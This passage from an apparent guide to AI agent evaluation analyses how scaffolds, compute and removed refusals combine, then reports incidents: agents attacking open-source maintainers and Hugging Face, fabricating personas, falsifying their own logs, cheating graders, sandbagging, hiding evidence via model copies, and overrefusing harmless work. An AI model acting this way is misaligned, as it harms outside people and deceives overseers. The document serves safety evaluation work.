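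Interactions are also hard to measure precisely. In an evenly divided two-by-two test, measuring the interaction takes four times as many attempts as measuring one method's average gain with the same margin of error. Very low success rates make this worse. At a success rate of 0.8%, 350 independent attempts produce fewer than three successes on average, and about 6% of the time they produce none. With no successes, the evaluator can't tell whether the gains multiply, because the formula divides by *S*₀. Some of the tasks should therefore be easy enough for the weakest set-up to complete occasionally.

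### Partial combinations

No published study appears to have varied scaffold, inference compute and refusals together on the same tasks, though one may exist. Several studies cross two factors, usually the model and the scaffold. Starace does this on GAIA, and *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) does it on a fixed set of scientific tasks.

Other projects change many settings, but mostly one at a time. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a joint exercise by several countries' AI safety institutes. In the cybersecurity part, each institute varied different settings, with changes that included adding reasoning instructions and removing the Python or command-line tools. Dividing up the settings saves work but doesn't show what happens when two of them change together. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity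 Agents* (2025) examines five ways of improving a hacking agent, most of them separately, and then compares them under the same compute budget. That comparison shows which method helps most for the compute it uses, but a method that does poorly by this measure alone may still be worth combining with another.

Developers face the same choice when they decide how thoroughly to test a model. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI tried keeping the best of several attempts in its cyber evaluations but rejected a recommendation to do so in all its evaluations, partly because it expected limited further gains. That forecast may have been right for gpt-oss, but small gains in partial experiments are a weak basis for it if something else was limiting the model at the time.

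### ClawsBench

*ClawsBench* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed crossed test of scaffolding. It varies two parts of the scaffold but does not vary the budget or refusals, and it measures harmful actions as well as success. The agents do office work in imitations of Gmail, Slack and Google's Calendar, Docs and Drive. Each imitation stores its contents in a database, and a program scores each attempt by comparing the database before and after.

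Of the 44 tasks, 20 are ordinary jobs, such as replacing a name throughout a set of documents. An attempt succeeds if it scores at least 0.8 out of 1. The other 24 are safety tasks, in which the agent could cause harm while doing a legitimate job, for instance by forwarding confidential figures to an outsider. Scores on these run from −1 to 1. An irreversible harmful action makes the score negative, and doing nothing scores zero. The *unsafe action rate* is the share of safety attempts with a negative score, and the *safe completion rate* is the share that score at least 0.8.

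The first of the aids is a set of *skills*, files that the agent can open when it needs an explanation of a service's commands. The second is a prompt with ten rules. Five concern safety, such as ignoring instructions hidden inside documents, and five concern the work itself, such as processing every item on a list and not just the first few. Li and colleagues wrote the rules after studying 1,200 trajectories from a pilot.

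The experiment covered six models and four scaffolds. All six models ran in OpenClaw, and some also ran in Claude Code, Codex or Gemini CLI (Google's coding agent), making 11 pairs of model and scaffold. Five pairs ran with all four combinations of the two aids, five with only "neither" and "both", and one with three combinations. Each of these 33 conditions had five attempts per task, which gave 7,224 attempts after excluding 36 lost to technical faults.

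In OpenClaw, the models completed 0% to 8% of the ordinary tasks without either aid and 39% to 63% with both. Their unsafe action rates rose from 0–4% to 7–23%. With both aids, the five best models' task success rates were within 10 points of one another, and the differences weren't statistically significant.

Gains of 39 to 63 points are much larger than the usual difference between two adequate scaffolds because the unaided agents lacked information about which commands would reach the services. Between 39% and 65% of the unaided attempts ended within three steps. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, for example, replied that it had no access to the user's email, although the tools were available. The coding scaffolds give a model more information about its tools by default, so GPT-5.4 reached 30% in Codex without either aid, compared with 1% in OpenClaw. With both aids, a model's success rate in its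 developer's scaffold was within about 6 points of its rate in OpenClaw.

The five complete pairs show how the two aids combine. Each cell gives the task success rate and then the unsafe action rate.

| Model and scaffold | Neither | Rules only | Skills only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, OpenClaw | 0%, 0% | 26%, 17% | 22%, 18% | 39%, 23% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Gemini CLI | 2%, 0% | 27%, 13% | 26%, 48% | 41%, 33% |
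| Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenClaw | 8%, 4% | 62%, 14% | 55%, 18% | 58%, 10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, OpenClaw | 0%, 0% | 58%, 15% | 58%, 9% | 56%, 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Code | 10%, 1% | 59%, 15% | 56%, 21% | 61%, 13% |

### When one aid replaces another

For Flash-Lite, the weakest model, the gains in task success were roughly additive. If they had been exactly additive, the success rate in OpenClaw would have been 48%. It was 39%, but the shortfall wasn't statistically significant. For Sonnet 4.6 in the same scaffold, the success rate was 58% with either aid alone and 56% with both, so each aid could substitute for the other.

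Li and colleagues think the stronger models had reached the limit of what they could do on these tasks. That is plausible, though only two of the 44 tasks went unsolved across all agents and conditions. The rule prompt may also help explain the result, because it already includes some of what the skills teach. Besides its rules, it names the commands for documents and email and gives instructions for posting to Slack. A strong model can probably work out the rest from these hints, while Flash-Lite needs more help.

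This is consistent with the invented example, where each method removes a different obstacle. The two ClawsBench aids partly remove the same one, the agent's ignorance of its tools. If either aid were enough for success and the two worked independently, at least one would work 42% of the time for Flash-Lite in OpenClaw, close to the actual 39%. For Sonnet 4.6 the figure would be 82%, far above the actual 56%, so the two aids must have helped mostly with the same tasks. An evaluator can use the same reasoning when choosing which methods to combine. A notes file and compaction both help an agent remember, so they may largely replace each other. The gains from removing refusals and improving the agent's memory are more likely to multiply.

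ClawsBench also offers limited evidence on how scaffolding and inference compute combine. Gemini 3.1 Pro had 15 minutes per attempt. In OpenClaw, it ran out of time in 6% of attempts without the aids and in 30% with both. More time would hardly have helped agents that gave up after a few tool calls, but it might well have helped once they had the guidance they needed. This would match the invented example, where a larger budget helps more with a better scaffold. Li and colleagues didn't test longer time limits, so the size of the effect is unknown.

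### Safe because unable

Without the aids, Claude Opus 4.6 took no unsafe actions in OpenClaw, but it also completed none of the safety tasks because it could barely use the services. With both aids, Gemini 3.1 Pro acted unsafely in 10% of attempts and completed 48% safely. Li and colleagues call the first kind of result "safe because unable" and the second "safe because careful". Comparing only the rates of unsafe action would make Opus look better.

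Some of the unaided agents were exceptions. When asked to remove inactive people from a Slack channel, Opus 4.6 objected that this would penalise staff on leave, although it had no safety rules to follow. But it also did none of the legitimate part of the task. GPT-5.4 in Codex could use some of the tools without help, and it acted unsafely in 10% of attempts, for instance by sending confidential data to outside clients.

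An agent can also appear safe because it refuses. Among models given both aids in OpenClaw, GPT-5.4 had the lowest unsafe action rate, at 7%, which Li and colleagues attribute partly to excessive refusal. In 39 attempts there, it stopped after reading a harmless warning that authentication was switched off in the imitation service. In Codex, it saw the same warning and carried on. With both aids, its safe completion rate was 41% in OpenClaw and 50% in Codex, where its unsafe action rate was 10%.

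Li and colleagues conclude that skills increase unsafe actions and that the rule prompt counteracts the increase. The evidence for the second claim is more mixed. Among the six pairs of model and scaffold with a skills-only condition, adding the rules lowered the unsafe action rate by 6 to 15 points in four and raised it by 4 or 5 points in the other two. Without skills, the rules always raised the rate, because they enabled the agents to act.

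Li and colleagues also cite a negative interaction, meaning that the two aids together produced fewer unsafe actions than the sum of their separate effects would predict. The interaction was statistically significant in two pairs. Some interaction of this kind would appear even if the rules made no agent more careful, because once either aid has turned a helpless agent into one that acts, the other can't do so again.

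A fairer measure looks only at attempts with a clear outcome. If *U* is the unsafe action rate and *C* the safe completion rate, the unsafe share of those attempts is

*U* / (*U* + *C*).

Adding the rules to the skills raised *U* from 18% to 23% for Flash-Lite in OpenClaw, but it raised *C* more, from 8% to 26%, so the unsafe share fell from 69% to 47%. The share fell in five of the six pairs and stayed at 21% in the other, Sonnet 4.6 in OpenClaw. The rules therefore seem to make most agents more careful, even where they also lead to more unsafe actions in total.

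Rules can backfire too. One task includes a legal document with the condition that nobody should amend the contracts until the clients have been notified. Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code noticed this condition but treated it as one of the embedded instructions that its rules required it to ignore, and changed all five contracts. In another case, Opus 4.6 was asked for a one-off inbox clean-up and created more than 23 permanent filters that would send future messages to the bin. No rule or skill called for this, and a less capable agent might not have managed it.

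The scaffold's own restrictions also seem to matter. With skills only, Flash-Lite acted unsafely in 48% of attempts in Gemini CLI and 18% in OpenClaw. Li and colleagues read both programs' code and found that OpenClaw blocks all but a few commands by default, while Gemini CLI allows a command if its safety checker fails to run. These settings probably explain the difference, but the researchers didn't test this by changing them.

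The gains and unsafe action rates may not be typical of office agents. Li and colleagues developed the aids on the same tasks they used for scoring, so the gains would probably be smaller on new tasks. They also designed the safety tasks to provoke violations. There were only 24 safety tasks, so the 95% intervals are wide, running from 8% to 40% for Opus 4.6's unsafe action rate of 23% and from 0% to 15% for GPT-5.4's rate of 7%.

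### Safety Under Scaffolding

Scaffolds made much less difference in a larger study by Gringras (2026), *Safety Under Scaffolding*, which tested answers to questions instead of actions. Six models answered questions about social bias and common misconceptions, and questions that tested whether they agreed with a user's opinion to please them (*sycophancy*) or refused when they should. Each model answered directly and in three scaffolds:

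- a ReAct loop with a calculator, a notepad and a text search;
- a scaffold in which a critic reviews the first answer;
- a *map-reduce* scaffold, which splits the question into parts, gives each part to a separate call of the model and combines the results.

Across 60,112 scored answers, the share of safe ones was 75.9% with direct questions, 75.1% with ReAct, 75.0% with the critic and 68.6% with map-reduce. Only the 7.3-point drop from direct questions to map-reduce was large enough to matter in practice.

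Much of that loss may come from the form of the test. Most questions were multiple choice, and the calls that worked on the parts usually didn't receive the answer options. Gringras put the options back for 200 questions. Four models recovered between 40% and 91% of what they had lost, and Llama 4 recovered nothing.

A separate experiment used the same questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form. On the safety questions, scores were about 5 to 20 points higher in the open-ended form. For sycophancy, the share of answers that resisted the user's opinion rose from 34% to 53%. Part of the difference may come from the scoring, because a program marked the multiple-choice answers and a model judged the open-ended ones.

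A different scaffold, which included the whole question in every call, had almost no effect when the question format was held constant. In multiple-choice form, the models gave 772 safe or correct answers out of 1,100 both with and without it. In open-ended form, they gave 837 with it and 843 without. The earlier 7.3-point loss came from another scaffold, so this comparison can't show how much of that loss was due to format.

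The averages also hide large changes in opposite directions. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. The critic made models slightly better at reporting that a passage didn't contain the answer, but lowered their accuracy from 84.9% to 67.9% when the passage did contain it.

Gringras then compared three chains that each made four calls to the model and differed only in their instructions. A neutral chain changed accuracy on the bias questions by less than 4 points. Strong instructions to look for bias lowered accuracy in all six models, by between 2 and 22 points. Because the number of calls was the same, the comparison shows that the instructions caused the drop, not the extra calls. An evaluator can use the same control to separate the effect of a new prompt from the effect of the compute it uses.

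The two studies' results conflict less than their headline figures suggest. A bare model can already fail Gringras's tests by giving a biased or sycophantic answer, but it can't forward a confidential file until it has a working email tool and can use it. ClawsBench therefore measures a change from being unable to act to being able to, which a question-based test will miss. Gringras acknowledges that the scaffolds in the main study were simple defaults, without the external tools that real products have.

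An evaluator who runs the eight-condition test should include safety tasks in every condition. The agent in the weakest set-up may have a low unsafe action rate only because it gives up early. A larger budget or fewer refusals could remove that protection, as the ClawsBench aids did.

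## What agents attempted beyond their assigned tasks

Many of the unaided agents in ClawsBench did no harm because they gave up within a few steps. In the summer of 2026, evaluators testing hacking skill ran far more capable agents for much longer, and some of those agents attacked people and organisations unconnected to the test.

### Capability, tries and completed actions

Suppose the accounting agent can't find the fault and considers breaking into the software supplier's server to look for a corrected version. Whether it could get in is a matter of capability, and whether it tries is a matter of propensity. Let *a* be the chance that it tries at some point in a run (one attempt at the assigned task), and *s* the chance that it succeeds if it tries. The share of runs with a completed break-in is then

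*a* × *s*.

A count of completed break-ins doesn't show how often the agent tries or how often its attempts succeed. If break-ins happen in 1% of runs, the agent may try every time and nearly always fail, or try in 1% of runs and always succeed. In the first case, a little more skill would make it much more dangerous. If the agent never tries, the evaluator learns nothing about *s* unless a separate test assigns a similar break-in as the task.

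Evaluators use elicitation to improve an agent's chances on the assigned task, but it can also raise the rate at which the agent attempts actions nobody assigned (*a*) and the rate at which those attempts succeed (*s*). If a new set-up raises *a* for break-ins from 2% to 10% and *s* from 10% to 50%, completed break-ins rise from 0.2% of runs to 5%, a 25-fold increase.

A larger budget raises *a* because a persistent agent has more opportunities to try something off limits. If a stuck agent has a 0.1% chance of doing so at each step, it has about a 10% chance of doing so at least once in 100 steps and an 86% chance in 2,000. The chance per step probably also rises as the agent runs out of legitimate ideas. Tools matter because an agent without a network connection can't contact a stranger.

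Fewer refusals can have a similar effect. A model that no longer declines the attacks it is asked to carry out may also be more likely to start others unasked, and models trained not to refuse did take harmful actions more often as agents. Switching off a classifier also lets an agent continue after its first hostile step, when the classifier might have ended the run.

### AISI's tests with internet access

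AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an exercise in July that compared a new cyber range with an existing one. Seven models made 122 runs in total. AISI gave the agents open internet access, so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 10 of the runs.

In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several people and used them to press the maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. The maintainer rejected the code. The agent also sent files and messages to other real people to persuade them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious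 code.

AISI found no real-world harm from these attempts, but it says several came close to succeeding and that human vigilance stopped them, rather than a technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent. Counting only successful attacks would have made these runs look much safer than they were.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%), and the remaining five models took none in 44 runs. These percentages are poor estimates of how often each model would do this again, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, along with accounts and materials that later agents found and used. Most of the actions also came from one agent's sustained effort.

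AISI's technical report, which Willison quotes, leaves open how far the model recognised that its targets were real people. Mistaking the whole internet for part of the simulation is different from knowingly deceiving a stranger, but the stranger is equally at risk in both cases.

### AISI's simulated test of GPT-6 Astra

AISI then looked for the same kind of behaviour in a simulation, where it could do no harm. It tested GPT-6 Astra before the model's public release, again without the cyber classifiers. According to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, AISI gave the agent a summary of earlier failed attempts. The agent could then keep looking for a legitimate solution or attack something outside the scope of the test.

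A *supply-chain attack* plants malicious code in software that others will install. Astra completed one without being asked in 29.2% of runs. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports a rate of 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. If Astra and Sol had the same number of runs, these percentages require at least 48 runs each, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

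These are rates of completed attacks, so they combine *a* and *s*. Sol might have tried more than 6.3% of the time and sometimes failed. AISI also found that Astra engaged in unsanctioned attack activity overall at a higher rate than the two older models, which suggests that it tried more often as well as succeeding more often. The two completion rates don't show how much each contributed to the difference.

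Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the older models never did. An automatic reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally carried out a complete attack on simulated internet targets.

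According to AISI, the main limitation is that Astra may have noticed signs that it was in a simulation. This could bias the result in either direction. An agent that believes nobody can get hurt may attack more freely, while one that suspects a safety test may behave better than usual.

OpenAI reports the opposite ranking in Astra's system card, which says the new model is better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In one of OpenAI's tests, Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. Both AISI's and OpenAI's results can be correct, because AISI's agents started from a record of failure, which may be when Astra is most likely to go beyond its scope, and the two tests may have counted different actions.

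### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cyber test left their test environment and reached outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI invited outside researchers to study the agents' behaviour. Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days on OpenAI's premises and report their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They had about 1,300 transcripts and a record of the agents' messages to one another.

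OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on tasks from ExploitGym and intended to keep them apart, but about 1,200 began communicating and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been in contact with the group for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined.

Most of the agents seem to have wanted to find out how OpenAI would score their work. They had already found a shortcut that gave them the right answers. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scorer would also check their transcripts and reject any answer they hadn't obtained in the intended way. They hoped that data on Hugging Face would show how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI had not implemented this check, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the answers they already had.

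Wijk and colleagues used AI agents to label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest period. An agent could have several motives:

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
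| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60 of the agents were motivated mainly by the scorer, and about 30 mainly by solutions. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these labels closely, and they note that the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

The agents often wrote in their reasoning that they were going beyond the task. Wijk and colleagues found no agent that decided the attack was an intended part of the task. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope but reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Ethical doubts seldom changed what the agents did. One agent declined to take part, and another avoided damaging Hugging Face's machines but carried on with the attack. A third vetoed a plan to email the owner of a dataset because it considered this social engineering.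 A search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did.

Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although Sol was one of the two models involved in the attack. It often adopted the viewpoint of the agent in the transcript, so the analysis may be too charitable. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had falsified parts of the record of its own actions. The cases the researchers found were small, obvious tests, but more skilful falsification would have been harder to notice.

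Later in July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during its own cyber tests. According to Help Net Security, a set-up error had left another company's testing environment connected to the internet.

### What caused the behaviour

AISI's runs and the Hugging Face incident both involved capable agents, tools and missing safeguards. That combination may explain what the agents attempted, but the evidence for each of the three methods is uneven.

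The evidence is weakest for removing refusals. Both AISI and OpenAI switched off cyber classifiers, but neither describes training a model to refuse less for these tests. Wijk and colleagues understand that neither model in the Hugging Face attack was a helpful-only version. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public. AISI designed its July exercise to compare two cyber ranges, so the results can't show what would have happened with the classifiers on or without internet access.

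The evidence on inference compute is better. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI found that agents with higher reasoning effort were more likely to join the unauthorised communication. Some had far more reasoning tokens than any product OpenAI sells would allow, and some ran for days. This fits the idea that a persistent agent has more chances to do something it isn't allowed to do. The comparison isolates the effect of reasoning effort only if agents at each effort level had the same mix of tasks, because task difficulty also mattered a great deal.

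After the incident, OpenAI tested how often a model compromises infrastructure outside the scope of its ExploitGym task. With the scaffold and system prompt of a released product, the rate could fall to less than 1% of the rate with the simpler prompts OpenAI uses for research models. This suggests a scaffold can reduce unsanctioned actions as well as enable them. But OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary, and it changed the scaffold and the prompt together, so the result doesn't show which of them helped. The report also names ChatGPT's scaffold in one passage and Codex's in another.

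Faulty tasks explain much of the Hugging Face incident. No model has solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks in OpenAI's tests, and some of these are probably impossible. The unsolved tasks make up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. In some of AISI's runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that it could succeed only by going beyond the intended task. But other agents in the same exercise went out of scope even though they had the instructions they needed to solve the task as intended.

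Training is another likely cause. OpenAI had trained the research model to persist and to collaborate with other agents. It later found that, during training, the model had increasingly probed its surroundings for tools it wasn't supposed to use and was sometimes rewarded for it. In one training task, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the website offered no way to set it. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time and received the reward. Serious cases of unauthorised communication between agents also became more common over one training run. If training taught the model these habits, a different model with the same tools, budget and faulty tasks might have behaved better.

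The cases show that strong elicitation gives an agent the time and means to act on such habits, but they don't show how much each method contributes. To measure this, an evaluator could use a simulation like the one AISI used for Astra, test every combination of budget, scaffold and safeguards on the same tasks, and count attempted and completed attacks separately. Half of the tasks could be impossible, to see whether agents refrain from attacks when a task is solvable.

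### Whether production safeguards would have helped

OpenAI argues that the safeguards in its released products would have flagged the activity. It says the cyber classifiers would have marked the agents' high-risk ExploitGym work as unsafe. It also reran some recorded transcripts through *auto-review*, a Codex feature in which a second model checks any tool call that needs special permission. Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript OpenAI tested.

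Wijk and colleagues did not assess this claim, but they think the classifiers would probably have blocked many of the actions. This is somewhat reassuring about customers' use of the released products. It helps evaluators less, because a classifier that flags hacking will also flag the hacking that a test assigns.

Auto-review is more promising for tests, since a reviewer could in principle allow attacks on the assigned target and block attacks on anyone else, but OpenAI has tried it only on recordings from this incident. Agents that knew about a reviewer might try to deceive it, as they tried to deceive the scorer. In its findings on Astra, AISI noted that OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block this behaviour. It added that isolation and monitoring may also be needed, and that even these could become less reliable as models improve.

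An alert also stops nothing unless someone acts on it. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the run.

### What to settle before a test

AISI drew lessons from its incident for itself and other evaluators. Much of its advice concerns decisions evaluators must make before the first run.

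The evaluator should state the full scope of the test. OpenAI notes that AISI's prompt named the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not, but gave no explicit rules for using the internet. Clear rules are not enough on their own, as Astra's behaviour showed after AISI rewrote its instructions. Many scaffolds automatically tell an agent to carry on whenever it asks a question, but an agent that asks whether it may attack an outsider should get a clear no. AISI is also adding checks that each task can be solved by the intended route.

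AISI now expects evaluators to justify any internet access, and it is building finer network controls into its cyber ranges. It advises evaluators to assume that a capable model may try to exceed its remit, and it thinks containment should not depend on the model choosing to stay inside. OpenAI likewise recommends several independent barriers, so that one mistake or unknown weakness doesn't let the model out.

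A test can still be demanding without internet access. In December 2026, AISI reported results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger defences than its earlier ranges and no deliberately planted way in. The agents ran with safeguards disabled and, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, without internet access. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168.

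Even this exercise had a set-up error, which gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended. The error makes the result a weaker measure of skill, but it put nobody outside at risk because the internet was off. The success rates also suggest that *s* is rising quickly. If a model like Astra tried the kind of attack that failed in July, a careful maintainer might not be enough to stop it.

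Monitoring has to work while the test is running. AISI's agents were active from 25 July, but its general security monitoring did not detect them until the 28th. The institute is now introducing live monitoring of each evaluation, which can flag or block actions outside the evaluation's scope. Because records were falsified in the Hugging Face case, it would also be sensible to keep the main log where the agents can't change it.

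The evaluator must also decide who can stop the test, and on what evidence. AISI ended all its runs and isolated the machines involved within an hour of the alert. OpenAI let its run continue in June. It paused cyber evaluations after an outage in early July and resumed them on 7 July, the day before the events that led to the attack began. It stopped the ExploitGym runs only after another alert on 19 July. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, it could have responded faster to some early signals. In June, the people on call knew that agents were communicating in an unplanned way, but did not know that outsiders would be affected. Whoever watches a test should therefore have the authority to end it on suspicion, without proof that the agents have reached anyone outside.

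## Checking and reporting the result

The agents that attacked Hugging Face could have got full marks for a skill they hadn't shown. Other agents fail tasks they could do because a tool crashes or the time runs out. An evaluator has to check for both kinds of error before anyone relies on the score.

### Scores that come out too high

If the evaluator tuned the scaffold on the test tasks, the score will usually be lower on new tasks. Counting only the best of many submissions also inflates the score, and a large gap between the first submission's score and the best one's is a sign of this. Reporting the best score is misleading only if the user described in the claim would have to guess which submission works.

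Agents tend to succeed too quickly when the answers have leaked. An agent that solves a day-long task in five steps has probably remembered the answer or found it somewhere. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman describe a search through old test records at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US government. The search found that some agents had looked up walkthroughs of hacking exercises online, and others had fetched newer versions of the program they were supposed to repair.

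Agents can also satisfy the scoring program without doing the task. In one of CAISI's internal tests, the agent is supposed to exploit a particular weakness in a server, but in 4.8% of attempts it passed by crashing the server with a generic denial-of-service attack. On SWE-bench Verified, agents passed in 0.2% of attempts by disabling checks in the tests. These figures cover only the successful cheating that CAISI found, so the true rates may be higher.

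Attempts to cheat are more common. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model tested tried to cheat on some of the institute's cyber tasks. GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of trajectories, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. More capable models did not clearly cheat more or less than others. AISI reads transcripts by hand to check that cheating hasn't inflated its published scores, and it knows of no score that was inflated this way.

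Asking the model whether it cheated is a poor check. When AISI asked, models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and often presented it as allowed. Their written reasoning didn't help much either, because it often left out the cheating. In some cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway.

Evaluators therefore have to examine what the agent did. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes using a model to review large numbers of transcripts. The model works from a list of known ways to cheat on each benchmark, with examples of what counts and what doesn't, and a category for anything new. AISI estimated how many cases its own monitor misses by testing it on cases that people had already identified.

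A burst of cheating on one task can also mean that the task is broken. AISI accidentally made one cyber task impossible to solve. The agent ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation system, which set off a security alert.

### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

Cheating sometimes leaves an evaluator without a usable score. In June, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks and detected more cheating than with any public model it had run in its ReAct scaffold. On one task, Sol's intermediate submissions contained exploits that would reveal information about the hidden tests. On another, Sol extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

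METR calculated the 50% time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of attempts with cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

METR fits a curve to the success rate at each task length, and the horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. For a strong model, that crossing depends on a few long tasks. Suppose an agent makes 20 attempts at the longest tasks in a suite. It solves 6 honestly, fails 8 and passes the other 6 by cheating. Its success rate on those tasks is 30% if the cheating attempts count as failures, 43% if they are excluded and 60% if they count as successes. At 60%, the curve is still above 50% at the longest task, so the horizon depends on extrapolating the curve beyond the data.

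METR did not consider any of the three estimates robust. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks, so the 71-hour and 270-hour estimates are unreliable. The 11.3-hour estimate is below that limit, but its interval extends to 40 hours. Discarding the cheating attempts also left no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR thinks the scaffold's prompts and the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so different prompts or wording might have changed all three estimates.

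Each scoring rule can bias the estimate. Counting cheating as failure underestimates a model that could have solved the same tasks honestly, while discarding those attempts overestimates a model that cheats mostly on tasks that are too hard for it. As with refusals, the evaluator can calculate a range but can't tell where in it the true figure lies. The evaluator would learn more by closing the loopholes and repeating the affected tasks than from any scoring rule.

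METR still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Those are reasonable grounds, but they make the outside evaluation depend partly on the developer's own figures. As with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI had the right to review and approve the report.

METR was somewhat reassured that Sol's misbehaviour was so obvious, and that OpenAI had caught and shared further incidents, including some in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. If a later model seemed to misbehave much less, METR might become more worried, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. A drop in detected cheating therefore does not by itself show that the scores have become more reliable.

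### Scores that come out too low

Broken tools usually cause failures in clusters. If the agent fails every task that needs a browser, the evaluator should test the browser before drawing conclusions about the model. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) searches transcripts for tool failures, problems with the answer format, guessing, and access to the correct answers.

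The model itself may also be running badly. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from an international network of government bodies that evaluate AI, warns that the same weights can perform differently depending on the provider. A provider may allow a shorter context window, for example, or store the weights less precisely to save memory (*quantisation*). The guide recommends a small trial run. If the results are far below the developer's published scores, the evaluator should find out why before paying for the full test.

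When a time or token limit is too tight, many attempts end at the limit while the agent is still making progress. An unsuitable scaffold is harder to notice, because the agent may stop on its own with most of its budget left. In *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026), the same model produced only plans in a weak scaffold but working methods for selecting data in a strong one. An evaluator who sees plans instead of finished work should try another scaffold before attributing the failure to the model.

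Checking the result takes longer than running the test. METR has the agent attempt each task six times, for about 1,000 attempts in all, which should take roughly a day. In practice it takes at least one to two weeks, because equipment breaks down and some tasks need repairs. METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag possible cheating, has several people review the flagged attempts, and checks whether the token budget was large enough. The analysis also needs checking. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its statistical method that had affected its published measurements.

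### Models that hide a skill

A model might also fail on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. This is harder to detect than a broken tool, because a skilfully faked failure looks the same as a real one.

A very low score on a multiple-choice test is one possible sign that a model is underperforming deliberately. A model that guesses on 100 four-option questions should get about 25 right, and it will get 17 or fewer only about 4% of the time. A much lower score suggests that the model can identify the right answers and is avoiding them. Neuropsychologists use the same reasoning to identify patients who fake memory loss. But *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) found that small models told to underperform favoured certain answer positions instead of avoiding the right answers. A model that always picks the first option will score about 25%, the same as guessing, if the right answers are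 evenly spread across positions. The test is also useless for most agent tasks, because guessing would almost never succeed, leaving no room to score below chance.

A more general approach is to test the elicitation itself on password-locked models, as METR's guidelines suggest. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, made such models by training them to imitate a much weaker one when the password was missing. If the model scores *L* when locked, *P* with the password and *E* after elicitation without it, the share of the hidden skill recovered is

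(*E* − *L*) / (*P* − *L*).

For example, if a model scores 20% when locked and 65% with the password, and elicitation raises the locked score to 56%, elicitation has recovered 80% of the hidden skill.

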